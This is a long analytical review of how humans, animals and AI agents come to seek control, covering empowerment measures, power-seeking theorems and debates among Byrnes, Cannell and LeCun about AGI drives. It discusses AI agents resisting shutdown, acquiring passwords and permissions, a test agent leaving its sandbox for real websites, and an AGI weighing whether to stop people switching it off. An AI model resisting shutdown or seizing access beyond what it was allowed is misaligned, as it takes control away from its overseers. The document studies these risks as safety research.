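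In *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, Hew and Bramley varied control and reward separately. Their 93 online participants tried to keep a moving value inside a target zone by adjusting two sliders. They lost one point for each adjustment and earned five for each moment in the zone. During training, the sliders worked reliably for some people and erratically for others, and the zone was large for some and small for others. Everyone then played with reliable sliders.

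People who had trained with erratic sliders made about 4.6 fewer adjustments per round, out of a possible 30. The size of the zone made no significant difference. This supports the view that lack of control, rather than infrequent reward, reduced the number of adjustments. But it doesn't settle the disagreement with Teodorescu and Erev, because the zone stayed the same size in both phases, so nobody went from rare rewards to frequent ones.

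Hew and Bramley also asked people how much control they felt they had. Those with reliable sliders gave higher ratings, as expected, but so did those with a large target zone, who had no more control than the rest. After accounting for which training people had received, the ratings did not help predict how often they adjusted the sliders. Participants may have unconsciously kept a better estimate than the one they reported. Or the erratic sliders may have taught them something like a habit of holding back, without changing what they believed about control.

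## Artificial agents: three ways from estimate to pursuit

Researchers have to infer what rats and people want from their behavior. With an artificial agent, they can often read the reward function that programmers wrote to train it. If the function includes a term for being in control, the agent has a built-in drive for control. If the agent pursues control without such a term, the pursuit must have another cause.

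An agent could pursue control through planning, if it works out that control will help it reach a goal. It could also learn to prefer control because control has accompanied other rewards. To plan for control, an agent needs to know what its actions do, and a recent theorem suggests that capable agents can hardly avoid learning this.

### What a capable agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its surroundings. By a model they mean approximate values for

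P(next state | current state, action)

These values include both probabilities in the contingency formula, so an agent that has them can work out whether it has control.

The theorem has several conditions. The world must have a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent must see the whole state, have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other. It must also be competent. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least some fraction f of the best possible chance. The error in the model is then at most

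√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1) × f)]

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.5, this gives:

| Steps in the longest goals (n) | Success compared with the best possible (f) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.71 |
| 51 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 51 | 50% | 0.14 |
| 101 | 50% | 0.10 |

The guarantee is nearly useless for two-step goals, but an agent that performed perfectly on 51-step goals would have a model accurate enough to tell probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 apart, so it could not confuse some control with none. An agent that succeeds only half as often as it could must handle goals about twice as long for the same guarantee to hold.

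The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a competent robot can meet its goal by opening either of two doors but has time to try only one. If it goes to the left door, that door is probably more likely to open. The robot's choices across a series of such either-or goals, some easier and some harder, narrow down the probabilities. Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow.

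An agent that only needs to get the right result with its next action is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if the agent performs perfectly. Rats that turn a wheel out of habit may be a natural example of succeeding without a model, since ending a shock takes a single learned response.

The theorem shows that a capable agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their world or choose partly at random, and shows that less general agents also contain a model. Neither result requires the agent to want control. The agent can have any goals, and it gets nothing extra for bringing them about itself.

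### Empowerment as a measurement

Empowerment turns the agent's knowledge of its actions into a single number. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what it later observes. Channel capacity is a term from communications engineering for the most information a line can carry reliably. Here the agent "sends" actions and "receives" observations:

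empowerment = maximum of [uncertainty about the result − uncertainty once the action is known]

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its actions. Suppose an agent has four buttons and sees which lamp lights up after it presses one. If it presses all four equally often, the values in bits are:

| What the buttons do | Uncertainty about the lamp | Uncertainty once the button is known | Empowerment |
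|---|---|---|---|
| Each lights a different lamp | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two light the red lamp and two the blue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All light the same lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each lights one of four lamps at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Four distinguishable results give two bits, because identifying one of them takes two yes-or-no questions. The agent in the last row is in much the same position as a yoked rat, since many things happen to it but none of them depend on what it does.

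Empowerment grows with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. On a large open grid, a robot that must move one square north, south, east or west at each step can reach four squares in one step, which gives it two bits of empowerment. In two steps it can end up on any of nine squares, which gives it about 3.2 bits.

Empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does. An agent that never touches the buttons in the first row still has two bits of empowerment, whereas transfer entropy is zero for a person who always picks blue. Both measures count influence over things the agent doesn't care about.

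### Empowerment as a reward

A programmer can have an agent calculate its empowerment and do nothing more with the number, or can add it to the reward:

reward = task reward + β × empowerment

Suppose one room contains a coin worth 1 point and has 2 bits of empowerment, and another contains a coin worth 2 points and has no empowerment. If β, the weight on empowerment, is 0, the agent goes to the second room. If β is 1, the first room is worth 3 points, so the agent goes there. The agent's estimate of control is the same in both cases, but it has a drive for control only when β is 1.

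Salge and colleagues gave an agent the sole goal of increasing its empowerment and put it in a world of movable blocks similar to Minecraft. The agent rearranged the blocks in ways that suited its body, so agents with different abilities built different structures. The agent also dealt with hazards in ways that kept it alive and made more of the world accessible.

In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023), an agent that could apply only weak pushes balanced an upside-down pendulum, though its programmers had not rewarded it for keeping the pendulum upright. A slight push near the top makes a large difference to where the pendulum goes next, so the agent's empowerment is high there. An observer who couldn't read the code might reasonably conclude that the agent's goal was to balance things.

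This kind of reward depends on how much the agent could influence, which makes it slightly different from the bonus for control in the earlier formulas. An agent with no other reward therefore has no reason to use its influence except to gain more of it or avoid losing it. Such a reward is closer to the preference for having options that Catania and Sagvolden found in pigeons than to a wish to be the one who stops the shock.

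Salge and colleagues cite learned helplessness as one motivation for empowerment, describing it as the claim that people learn to avoid situations where their actions have random effects or no effect. But the classic experiments never let subjects choose whether to have control, so they offer little support for rewarding control.

### Measuring language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) used empowerment only as a measurement of language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions, such as which link to click. The agents worked on ordinary tasks, and the method for estimating empowerment did not use the goals or rewards. It measured how much an agent's actual choices affected what happened later, so an agent stuck in a loop scored lower than one that moved around purposefully in the same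 place.

Agents with more empowerment usually did better at their tasks. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, average empowerment fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in a disk-moving puzzle and from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a small grid world, and performance fell too. Empowerment and performance were strongly correlated (0.83 to 0.94) on three of four kinds of website. They were unrelated on the fourth, an online shop, where the difficulty may have been reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page.

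In another test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could reach a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, with no reward for doing so. Typing valid login details had an estimated average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but this method's estimates can.)

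The agent gained control over much more of the site, but it had been told to complete tasks that required access. Its behaviour fits instrumental pursuit of control and can be explained without a drive for autonomy. Song and colleagues caution that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent seeks power.

A high score doesn't guarantee useful control. A model from Alibaba left the test copy of Reddit for real websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its score but didn't help with its tasks. In a customer-service test, small models scored higher than a larger one because they invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages.

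### Two doors

An example shows how to distinguish planning for control from a built-in bonus for it. One of two doors hides 10 points. An agent that can see which door it is and is free to choose gets 10 points. An agent assigned a door at random gets 5 on average. An agent that cares only about points should be willing to give up to 5 of them for the right to choose.

If both doors hide 10 points, the right to choose is worth nothing to this agent. A second agent, which gets a bonus of 1 point whenever it makes the choice, would still trade up to 1 point for that right.

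| Where the points are | Points if it chooses | Points if assigned a door | Most it would pay without a bonus | Most it would pay with a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind one door, and the agent sees which | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Behind one door, and the agent can't see which | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Behind both doors | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

If the two agents must give up 3 points to choose, they behave identically, doing so in the first case and refusing in the others. If they must give up half a point, only the agent with the bonus does so in the last two cases. A useful test must therefore deduct few points and offer a choice that brings no other advantage.

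Even then, the agent has to know that choosing brings no advantage. Suppose it must decide whether to give up points for the right to choose before it learns what the doors hide. Half the time only one door hides 10 points, and the agent will see which one; the other half of the time, both do. The right to choose is now worth 2.5 points on average to an agent with no bonus. If it gives up 2 points and both doors turn out to hide 10, choosing gains it nothing, and an observer who saw only that round could mistake good planning for a desire for control.

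### A preference nobody built in

Unlike the two agents in the illustration, many artificial agents learn what to prefer. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes the usual method, in which an agent learns a value for each action in each situation. This value is an estimate of all the reward that will follow, with later rewards usually counting for less. Situations that lead to reward therefore acquire value, even if the reward function gives no reward for reaching them.

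Suppose an agent visits two boxes and receives the same shocks in both, but can control them only in the first. The shocks cause 4 points of distress, which counts as negative reward. Detecting control halves the distress, much as it dampens part of the stress response in male rats. After each visit, the agent moves its value for that box halfway towards the reward it just received.

| Visits to each box | Value of the box with control | Value of the box without control | Difference |
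|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1.75 | −3.5 | 1.75 |

The difference approaches 2, so the agent will eventually give up almost 2 points to enter the box with control. The shocks are the same in both boxes, and nobody gave the agent a bonus for control. Yet it would pass the test for a drive for control if the experimenter matched the boxes only on shocks.

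This is a serious problem for the claim that an agent can estimate control without coming to want it. One reply is that the reward function does contain something like a bonus. If c is the agent's estimate of control, from 0 to 1, then

reward = −distress × (1 − c/2) = −distress + (c × distress)/2

The last term rewards the agent for believing it has control, whether or not it does. A button that only seemed to work would be as rewarding as one that did, as long as the agent never found out. A programmer could build this in unintentionally by letting the estimate of control reduce distress.

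But the term disappears when there is no distress. Under the formula, this agent would give up reward to control shocks, but not to choose between two doors that both hide 10 points. An agent with a general drive for control would give up reward in both cases.

But a learned preference may spread beyond the situations that produced it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to pursue keys as well as chests, and in a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent that had often needed control might similarly keep seeking it when it is no longer useful. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. That is plausible for keys,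 which are useless once the chests are open, but control is useful in so many situations that even broad training may give an agent few occasions to learn when it isn't.

Experience won't always remove a learned preference. Suppose the shocks stop in both boxes. If the agent visits both, the values it assigns them rise towards zero and its preference fades. If it always chooses the box with control, it never discovers that the other is now harmless, so it keeps avoiding it. To find out whether a preference is learned, an experimenter may therefore have to make the agent enter the situation it avoids.

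The three sources of control-seeking lead to different behaviour when control no longer brings any benefit:

| Source | What the reward function contains | What happens when control becomes useless |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Only the goal | The agent stops seeking control once it knows |
| Built-in bonus | The goal and a term for control | The agent continues |
| Learned preference | The goal, and perhaps distress that control reduces | The agent continues until new experience corrects its values |

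A programmer can remove one cause of learned preferences by keeping the estimate of control out of the reward. In the model that Kim and colleagues fitted to people's choices, for example, the estimate changes how consistently a person picks the better option but not how rewarding a win is. An agent built this way could still learn to value control if control regularly led to more points. So leaving control out of the reward function rules out a built-in drive for it but doesn't guarantee that the agent will be indifferent to control after training.

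### Theorems about power

If control helps with many goals, agents with very different goals might all plan to get it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the reward for each place is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one place can expect 0.5. If it can choose between two places, the better one will be worth 0.67 on average, and the best of three 0.75.

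In a simplified version of the paper's main example, an agent can end up in one of four states. One of them is being switched off, which it can't undo. The agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, so only the state it ends up in matters. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Being switched off has the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by avoiding it.

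Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, keeping more options open is at least as good as the alternative for at least half of these rearrangements of any reward function. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure to at least three quarters for an example like this one.

The theorems assume an agent that behaves optimally in a world with a finite number of states. They also assume that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, as a set of three destinations contains a copy of any set of two.

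The result isn't true by definition, because gaining power can be a detour. Suppose an agent can take a direct road to two destinations, or a slower road to a junction that leads to those two and a third. The junction gives the agent more power, but if each destination is equally likely to be the best one, the direct road is the better choice two times out of three.

None of these reward functions needs a term for control, so the theorems are about control as a planned means to reward. An agent that avoided being switched off for this reason could seem to be resisting other people's control. But it would have the same reason to disable an automatic shutdown timer, which has no intention to control it.

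Turner and colleagues point out that trained agents are rarely optimal and usually can't see everything relevant to their task. They say their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad argues that the theorems are too weak to support fears of an AI catastrophe. Even if most goals favour avoiding shutdown, it doesn't follow that an agent would disempower humanity to avoid it. Agents can have several goals at once. Money would help most people with many of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact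 with.

Thorstad also objects to the way the theorems count options. Suppose a programmer replaces the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either programmers can solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

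This is a good objection to counting states, because the count depends partly on how someone describes the world. It is a weaker objection to the idea that shutdown interferes with most goals. Being switched off would not help an agent cure a disease, and neither would having a thousand options unrelated to that goal.

Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards doesn't show what the agent is likely to want. Most people value helping an old woman across the road above robbing her, and that isn't a matter of luck. Training doesn't assign rewards at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. To predict whether a particular agent will seek power, we would need to know which goals its training tends to produce, and the theorems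 don't cover that.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings, but still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. Tarsney argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this often doesn't help us predict what an agent will do. For example, if one key opens a library and another opens a workshop, we can't say which key gives the agent more power unless we know whether it wants to read or build.

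Tarsney expects the prediction to be more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A key that opened every door in the building would be worth having whether the agent wanted to read or build, provided the agent didn't have to give up too much to get it.

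## Arguments about AGI without a drive for autonomy

An AGI may learn to value control, or plan to get it, even if its developer leaves a drive for control out of its reward function. The developer also has to decide which drives to include instead. Steven Byrnes has proposed copying some of them from people.

### Copying human drives and editing them

Byrnes describes two routes to a safe brain-like AGI. In the first, developers decide exactly what the AGI should try to do, such as design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and build it to want that. In the second, which Byrnes calls "social-instinct AGI", they work out which innate drives lead people to be kind (some of the time) and give the AGI similar ones. The AGI would then develop its own goals from those drives and its experience, as a person does. Byrnes thinks researchers should pursue both routes because nobody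 knows whether either will work, although people are evidence that social drives can produce kindness.

Byrnes lists schadenfreude, teenage rebellion, rage and lust for power among the instincts that developers would probably want to leave out of the copy. Lust for power is a wish for power over others, and teenage rebellion is close to resisting control by others. Nothing on the list matches a liking for doing things oneself, so the proposal doesn't clearly call for removing a drive for control.

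Whether developers could make these edits depends on how the brain produces the drives. Byrnes thinks one innate circuit underlies schadenfreude and picking fights, and a separate one underlies compassion for friends. If so, a developer could turn down the first, perhaps to zero, and turn up the second. Byrnes expects side effects, though there may be ways around them, and warns that some good and bad social drives may be impossible to separate.

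Byrnes's more recent writing contains an example of each problem. People find it rewarding when others think well of them, and Byrnes argues that this drive makes them follow norms but also seek credit and status. A developer who removed this drive to stop an AGI from chasing status would also lose the norm-following.

As a side effect, an AGI with no drive for control might not understand why people want it. People understand others' feelings partly by briefly feeling something similar, so an AGI that lacked an emotion might misread it in people. Byrnes raises this worry about spite, and suggests that an AGI might need a little of it, perhaps only during training. Similarly, a care robot with no drive for control might button an elderly man's shirt every morning because that is quicker, and not understand why he minds.

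Editing also weakens one of the arguments for copying people. Evidence about human behaviour would apply directly to an AGI that resembled people in every respect. Byrnes points out that an AGI won't resemble them that closely, since it is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community and may have many more neurons. Removing a drive makes it even less like any person whose behaviour we can check. Developers would then need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral behaviour, and nobody has one. Byrnes also expects competitive pressure to replace generous AGIs with ruthless ones, which could undo the edits.

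### One general drive or many specific ones

To remove a drive, developers have to know what it consists of. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes disagrees with Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, over whether people are born with a general drive for empowerment. Both use "empowerment" loosely to mean having many future options.

Cannell thinks a baby's brain learns to predict what it will sense, and chooses actions that bring useful information or keep options open. In this view, a child learns to influence its parents from the same signal it used as a baby to learn to control its limbs, because the parents' decisions affect so much of what the child can do. A wish for status then grows out of this learning, so evolution didn't have to build it in separately.

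Byrnes thinks evolution gave people many specific drives, such as a fear of heights, that tend to keep their options open even though no part of the brain calculates empowerment. A toddler who backs away from a cliff edge avoids a fall that would leave few options, but the toddler isn't thinking about options. People also learn what is useful. Byrnes likes having money, for example, because it has bought other things Byrnes wanted.

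Byrnes's main objection to Cannell is that a baby couldn't realistically calculate which actions will empower it. Even an adult can find this hard. For example, lock picks give someone more options if they get locked out, but fewer if they get searched by the police, and on a remote mountain the picks are only extra weight. Cannell replies that a brain only has to estimate its options from what it knows so far, and that artificial agents rewarded for keeping their options open can learn to walk.

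Byrnes accepts that a general signal could teach walking, but doubts that people learn to walk from that signal alone. Newborns make stepping movements long before their muscles are ready for walking. Extra rewards for specific movements should also speed up learning, so Byrnes expects evolution to have provided them.

Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about Cannell's pets. The dog likes to chase the cat and pin it to the floor. Cannell thinks the cat runs because it has learned that it can do very little once the dog catches it. Byrnes replies that this explains why the cat runs once a game has begun, but not why two animals with nothing to compete for start a game when they could be resting.

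If Cannell is right, an AGI modelled on people would have one general drive for control that developers could turn down, but it would also be learning to use its body through that drive. There may be no such drive to remove if Byrnes is right that people seek control for many different reasons, and partly because they have learned from experience that it is useful.

Byrnes also argues that genes can't make people want something as abstract as status. The brain forms that concept during life, and the genome contains no information about which neurons will represent it. The same reasoning should apply to autonomy. An innate drive for control would have to respond to something simpler that usually accompanies control, such as an object moving just after a baby moves.

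### Five kinds of evidence for an innate drive

In the discussion that followed, Byrnes listed five kinds of evidence that a behaviour comes from an innate drive rather than just from learning or reasoning.

| Evidence | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|
| Very young or simple animals do it from the start | Baby mice run from an approaching bird the first time they see one |
| The benefit comes too late for an animal to learn from it | Young animals play-fight years before they may need to fight |
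| The behaviour is heritable | Some people care much more about status than others, partly because of their genes |
| People do it even when it doesn't help them | People get angry at fictional characters |
| It involves specific involuntary reactions, or the hypothalamus or brainstem | People laugh when they are having fun |

There is little evidence about control from the very young. Even the babies who kicked to move a mobile had weeks beforehand to learn that moving brings results. Newly hatched chicks might be better subjects, since they can walk and peck within hours.

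Control often brings an immediate benefit, as when a rat turns a wheel and a shock stops, so an animal could easily learn to like it. A baby kicking to move a mobile is more like an animal play-fighting. The kicking brings no food or comfort, and if the baby gets better at controlling its legs, that may not be useful for months. Something innate probably keeps the baby kicking, but it could be curiosity rather than a desire for control.

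Twin studies could give a rough estimate of how heritable the desire for control is, by doubling the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. If scores on the Desirability of Control scale had a correlation of 0.40 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins, the estimate would be 30%. But genes that make someone strong or clever also make control more useful to them, so they might learn to like it. Cannell adds that genes could affect how much weight a person gives to general drives such as curiosity, without creating a specific one.

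The best evidence that people are born wanting control is that they pay for it even when it is useless. In one experiment, they paid to choose a shape themselves although the winning shape was random. Byrnes considers such behaviour strong evidence of an innate drive, but concedes that people may learn a simple rule without learning its exceptions. One such rule is that choosing for yourself usually works out better, and people have little time to unlearn it during an hour in a laboratory.

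Involuntary reactions are harder to interpret. Babies smile when they make a mobile move, though they may be enjoying its predictability. The striatum responds when adults are about to choose, but it also responds to rewards that people have learned to value, and Byrnes counts it among the parts of the brain that learn from scratch.

When a male rat has control, its prefrontal cortex inhibits the raphe, which is in the brainstem. This suggests that a learned estimate of control can reach the innate part of the brain, as it would have to if control were innately rewarding. But researchers know only that the signal prevents passivity and fear, not that it makes rats want control.

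### From detecting control to wanting it

Someone might argue that because brains have a circuit for detecting control, a brain-like AGI would have one too, and a drive for autonomy would come with it. Nobody seems to have published this argument about AGI, but Leotti and colleagues came close to making it about people when they cited the rat circuit as evidence that the need for control is innate.

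The argument starts from the premise that the brain detects control as a fact about the world, and concludes that an AGI would want control. It doesn't explain where the want comes from, and a system can detect control without wanting it.

A better version of the argument relies on the benefits of control. The agent in the last section came to prefer the box where control reduced its distress. An AGI could come to like control in the same way if developers copied the circuit's effect on distress along with its ability to detect control.

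Developers could test whether detecting control is enough to create a liking for it by training two versions of an AGI. In the first, the estimate of control would change how bad the harm is, and in the second it would only affect which action the AGI takes. The developers would then offer both versions control that brings no advantage. If only the first version gave something up to get that control, detecting control would not have been enough to create the liking.

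Developers may also add a drive for control on purpose. AI pioneer Yann LeCun has proposed a brain-inspired machine with hard-wired equivalents of pain, hunger and other drives. Byrnes quotes the proposal in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun suggests, for example, that the machine could feel good "when influencing the state of the world to motivate agency". This drive for control would come from a programmer rather than from the machine's ability to tell what its actions do.

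### Whether an AGI would be helpless without the drive

Another argument is that animals without control become passive, so an AGI without a drive for control would be passive too. This argument is also a reconstruction. The nearest published claim may be in *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper that says powerful AGI agents will necessarily need autonomy and self-motivation. But an agent can be autonomous in the sense of working without step-by-step instructions and still not mind when someone takes over.

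The argument rests on a confusion between having no control and not wanting any. The helpless animals could not stop the shocks, however much they might have wanted to. An AGI with no drive for control could still have plenty of control, and would have a reason to use it whenever that helped it get something else it wanted.

The argument is more convincing for the start of training, when an AGI doesn't yet know that its actions do anything. LeCun similarly argues that rewarding actions with a visible effect would expose the machine to a wider range of situations while it learns how the world works.

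Suppose a robot has four possible moves at each step and gets a reward only after ten correct moves in a row. If it moves at random, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Now suppose that only correct moves have a visible effect, that the robot gets a small reward for each one, and that it can retry a step without starting over. It will need about four tries per step, or 40 in total.

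Curiosity could also get the robot to start acting. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun describes a form of curiosity in which a machine tries actions whose results it can't yet predict. This curiosity fades as the machine learns. Once the machine knows that a switch turns on a lamp, curiosity gives it no reason to press the switch again, while a drive for control still might. A developer who worries about an AGI gathering power should therefore prefer curiosity to a drive for control.

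But curiosity isn't directed at any particular subject. Byrnes points out that a curious AGI might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology. A drive for control would steer it away from clouds, because it can't influence them. Byrnes instead suggests giving the AGI an innate tendency to pay attention to things like human speech.

An AGI may therefore need some built-in motive early on, and a drive for control is one candidate. Researchers could compare how well agents learn with a bonus for control, with a bonus for curiosity and with neither. They should also check what happens when they remove the bonus. An experienced AGI may no longer need the bonus, as Byrnes argues about curiosity, but by then it could have learned to value control.

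### Learned, but not easy to leave out

The revised theory of helplessness might suggest a more hopeful argument, which is also a reconstruction. Passivity is the default response to prolonged harm, and animals have to learn that they have control. The wish for control must therefore be learned too, and developers can leave it out.

But the rat learns a belief about the wheel, and the theory doesn't establish whether it also had to learn to want control. That desire could be innate, just as a child doesn't have to learn to be hungry but does have to learn where the biscuits are.

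Even if the wish for control is learned, developers can't prevent it by leaving it out of the reward function, because it was never there. Just as Byrnes came to like money, an AGI that works in an office may come to like having passwords, budgets and permissions, because they help with nearly every task.

One could repair the argument by focusing on the AGI's experience. If the wish for control comes from finding control useful, developers could train the AGI in situations where extra control never helps. Byrnes's views on upbringing suggest that the effect of this training wouldn't last, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning afterward. Similarly, adults who move to a distant city often drop habits their parents taught them.

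For example, suppose an AGI finishes training with no liking for spare permissions, but at work they turn out to be worth 10 points on each task. If each task moves the AGI's valuation of them a tenth of the remaining way towards 10, the valuation will rise from 0 to about 5.2 after seven tasks.

Byrnes thinks early experience matters somewhat, especially if an AGI soon takes irreversible actions or modifies itself in ways that lock in its early wishes. But developers would also have to keep extra control from helping the AGI do its tasks. They could automatically grant the permissions each task requires and withdraw them afterwards, so that the AGI never benefits from keeping them. This would be hard to do for every kind of control an AGI might find useful.

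### No drive, no resistance

The argument that an AGI without a drive for autonomy would not resist people's control resembles one that LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that people overestimate the risk of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance. In their view, animals evolved a survival instinct but AI did not have to, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it. They note that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies.

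LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence doesn't supply a goal. But they argue that because an AI need not want dominance for its own sake, it is unlikely to take control for any reason. This doesn't follow, because an AI might take control to achieve some other goal, just as an elephant with no interest in dominance may break a fence to reach water.

In remarks that Parlons Futur reproduces, the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected to LeCun that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself even if nobody programmed it to, because it can't fetch the coffee if it no longer works.

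The word "drive" also causes confusion because it is used in two senses. LeCun and Zador mean a built-in motive. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) uses the word for tendencies that advanced AI systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". Russell's robot has a drive to protect itself in Omohundro's sense but not in LeCun and Zador's.

Giuffrida's (2026) master's thesis, *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, makes the opposite mistake. Giuffrida argues that intelligence requires problem-solving, that problem-solving requires autonomy, and that autonomous agents "inherently resist containment and control". The argument uses "autonomy" first to mean the ability to solve problems independently, and then to mean resistance to others' control. A system can have the first without the second. For example, a satnav can find a route by itself but doesn't resist when the driver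 turns it off.

Giuffrida doesn't claim that AI needs human-like drives to resist, and also appeals to goals that many agents would share because they help achieve other goals. That is a better argument for expecting resistance, but it predicts resistance only when resisting is useful.

In both of these published arguments, a motive or an ability is mistaken for resistance. Neither moves from an estimate of control to a desire for it. Clear examples of that mistake are hard to find in writing about AGI, so the claim that it is common there has little support. The evidence is better for psychology, where researchers have listed beliefs about control and the desire for control under the same heading.

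A more defensible version of LeCun and Zador's argument is that an AGI without a drive for autonomy would resist only when resisting helped it reach some other goal. People could then make resistance less likely by changing the AGI's goals or making resistance less useful.

LeCun's proposals now go beyond leaving drives out. Fortune (2025) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, had argued that AI would eventually become power-hungry and that companies should give it "maternal instincts" towards people. LeCun replied that Hinton was describing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun wants to hard-wire empathy and submission to humans as the machine equivalent of instincts. A drive to submit would give an AGI a reason not to resist, which merely lacking a drive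 for autonomy would not.

Byrnes doubts that anyone knows how to build such drives. In a critique of LeCun's earlier design, Byrnes imagines developers training a program to score what the machine sees. The score rises when people nearby are happy, keep the machine company or praise it, and falls when they are in pain. The machine could get the best possible score by strapping people to beds, keeping them on morphine and heroin, and listening to them thank it. Byrnes doesn't claim that the machine would necessarily do this, but sees no strong reason to think it wouldn't do something similar.

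### How much removing the drive would change

The main objection to relying on the removal of a drive for autonomy is that an agent with almost any goal has some reason to want control. Byrnes illustrates this with three drives in LeCun's design:

- A machine that dislikes a low battery has reason to make sure it can recharge without asking anyone.
- A machine that dislikes pain has reason to stop people from being able to hurt it.
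- A curious machine has reason to get access to interesting things without permission.

Developers could try removing all three. But Byrnes thinks that an AGI may not work without curiosity, and that wanting to design a better solar cell would create the same problem. The theorems about power support part of this argument, because they apply to agents with no drive for control.

Removing the drive could still make a difference. Suppose an AGI is deciding whether to stop people from switching it off. The effort and risk involved count for 5 points against resisting, and a drive for autonomy, if it has one, adds 3 points in favor.

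| State of the task | Value of staying on for the task | Net value of resisting without the drive | Net value of resisting with the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| Nearly finished | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Just begun | 20 | 15 | 18 |

The AGI resists when the net value is positive, so removing the drive changes its behavior only when the task is nearly finished. If the drive were worth 10 points, the AGI would resist even after finishing, so removing the drive would matter more. If the loss from resisting rose to 25 points, the AGI would not resist in any of the three cases, with or without the original 3-point drive. Developers who remove the drive therefore still need to consider what the AGI would gain from control and lose by resisting.

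Drexler, who has written about AI safety, questions whether a capable AI has to be this kind of agent. AI systems didn't evolve through a struggle to survive and reproduce, and Drexler thinks people too readily assume that any capable problem-solver must resemble an animal. A system that designs a solar cell on request and then stops may have no lasting goal that a shutdown would interrupt. But brain-like AGI would, by definition, have learning and motivation much like an animal's. Drexler's point is therefore a stronger argument for building another kind of AI than for expecting brain-like AGI not to seek control.

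Cannell would have the AGI pursue empowerment for people instead of for itself. Byrnes objects that people want options so that they can use them, and using one often means giving up others. Someone who spends their savings on a house can no longer spend them on anything else, so an AGI that wanted people to have as many options as possible might try to stop them from buying it. Cannell suggests having the AGI maximise people's options up to a certain year and not care how they use them afterwards. Byrnes agrees that this would solve that particular problem.

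Byrnes hopes to give an AGI some motives that aren't about future outcomes. A person who takes pride in being honest may refuse to lie even when a lie would help them get what they want. An AGI with similar pride might refuse to deceive the people in charge of it, even if deceiving them would help with its task. It would also need to care about the future, or it would be bad at working out what is important. But if it cared too much about the future, it would try to escape people's control and act on its own. Byrnes thinks some people strike this balance, but doesn't know how to set it in an AGI.
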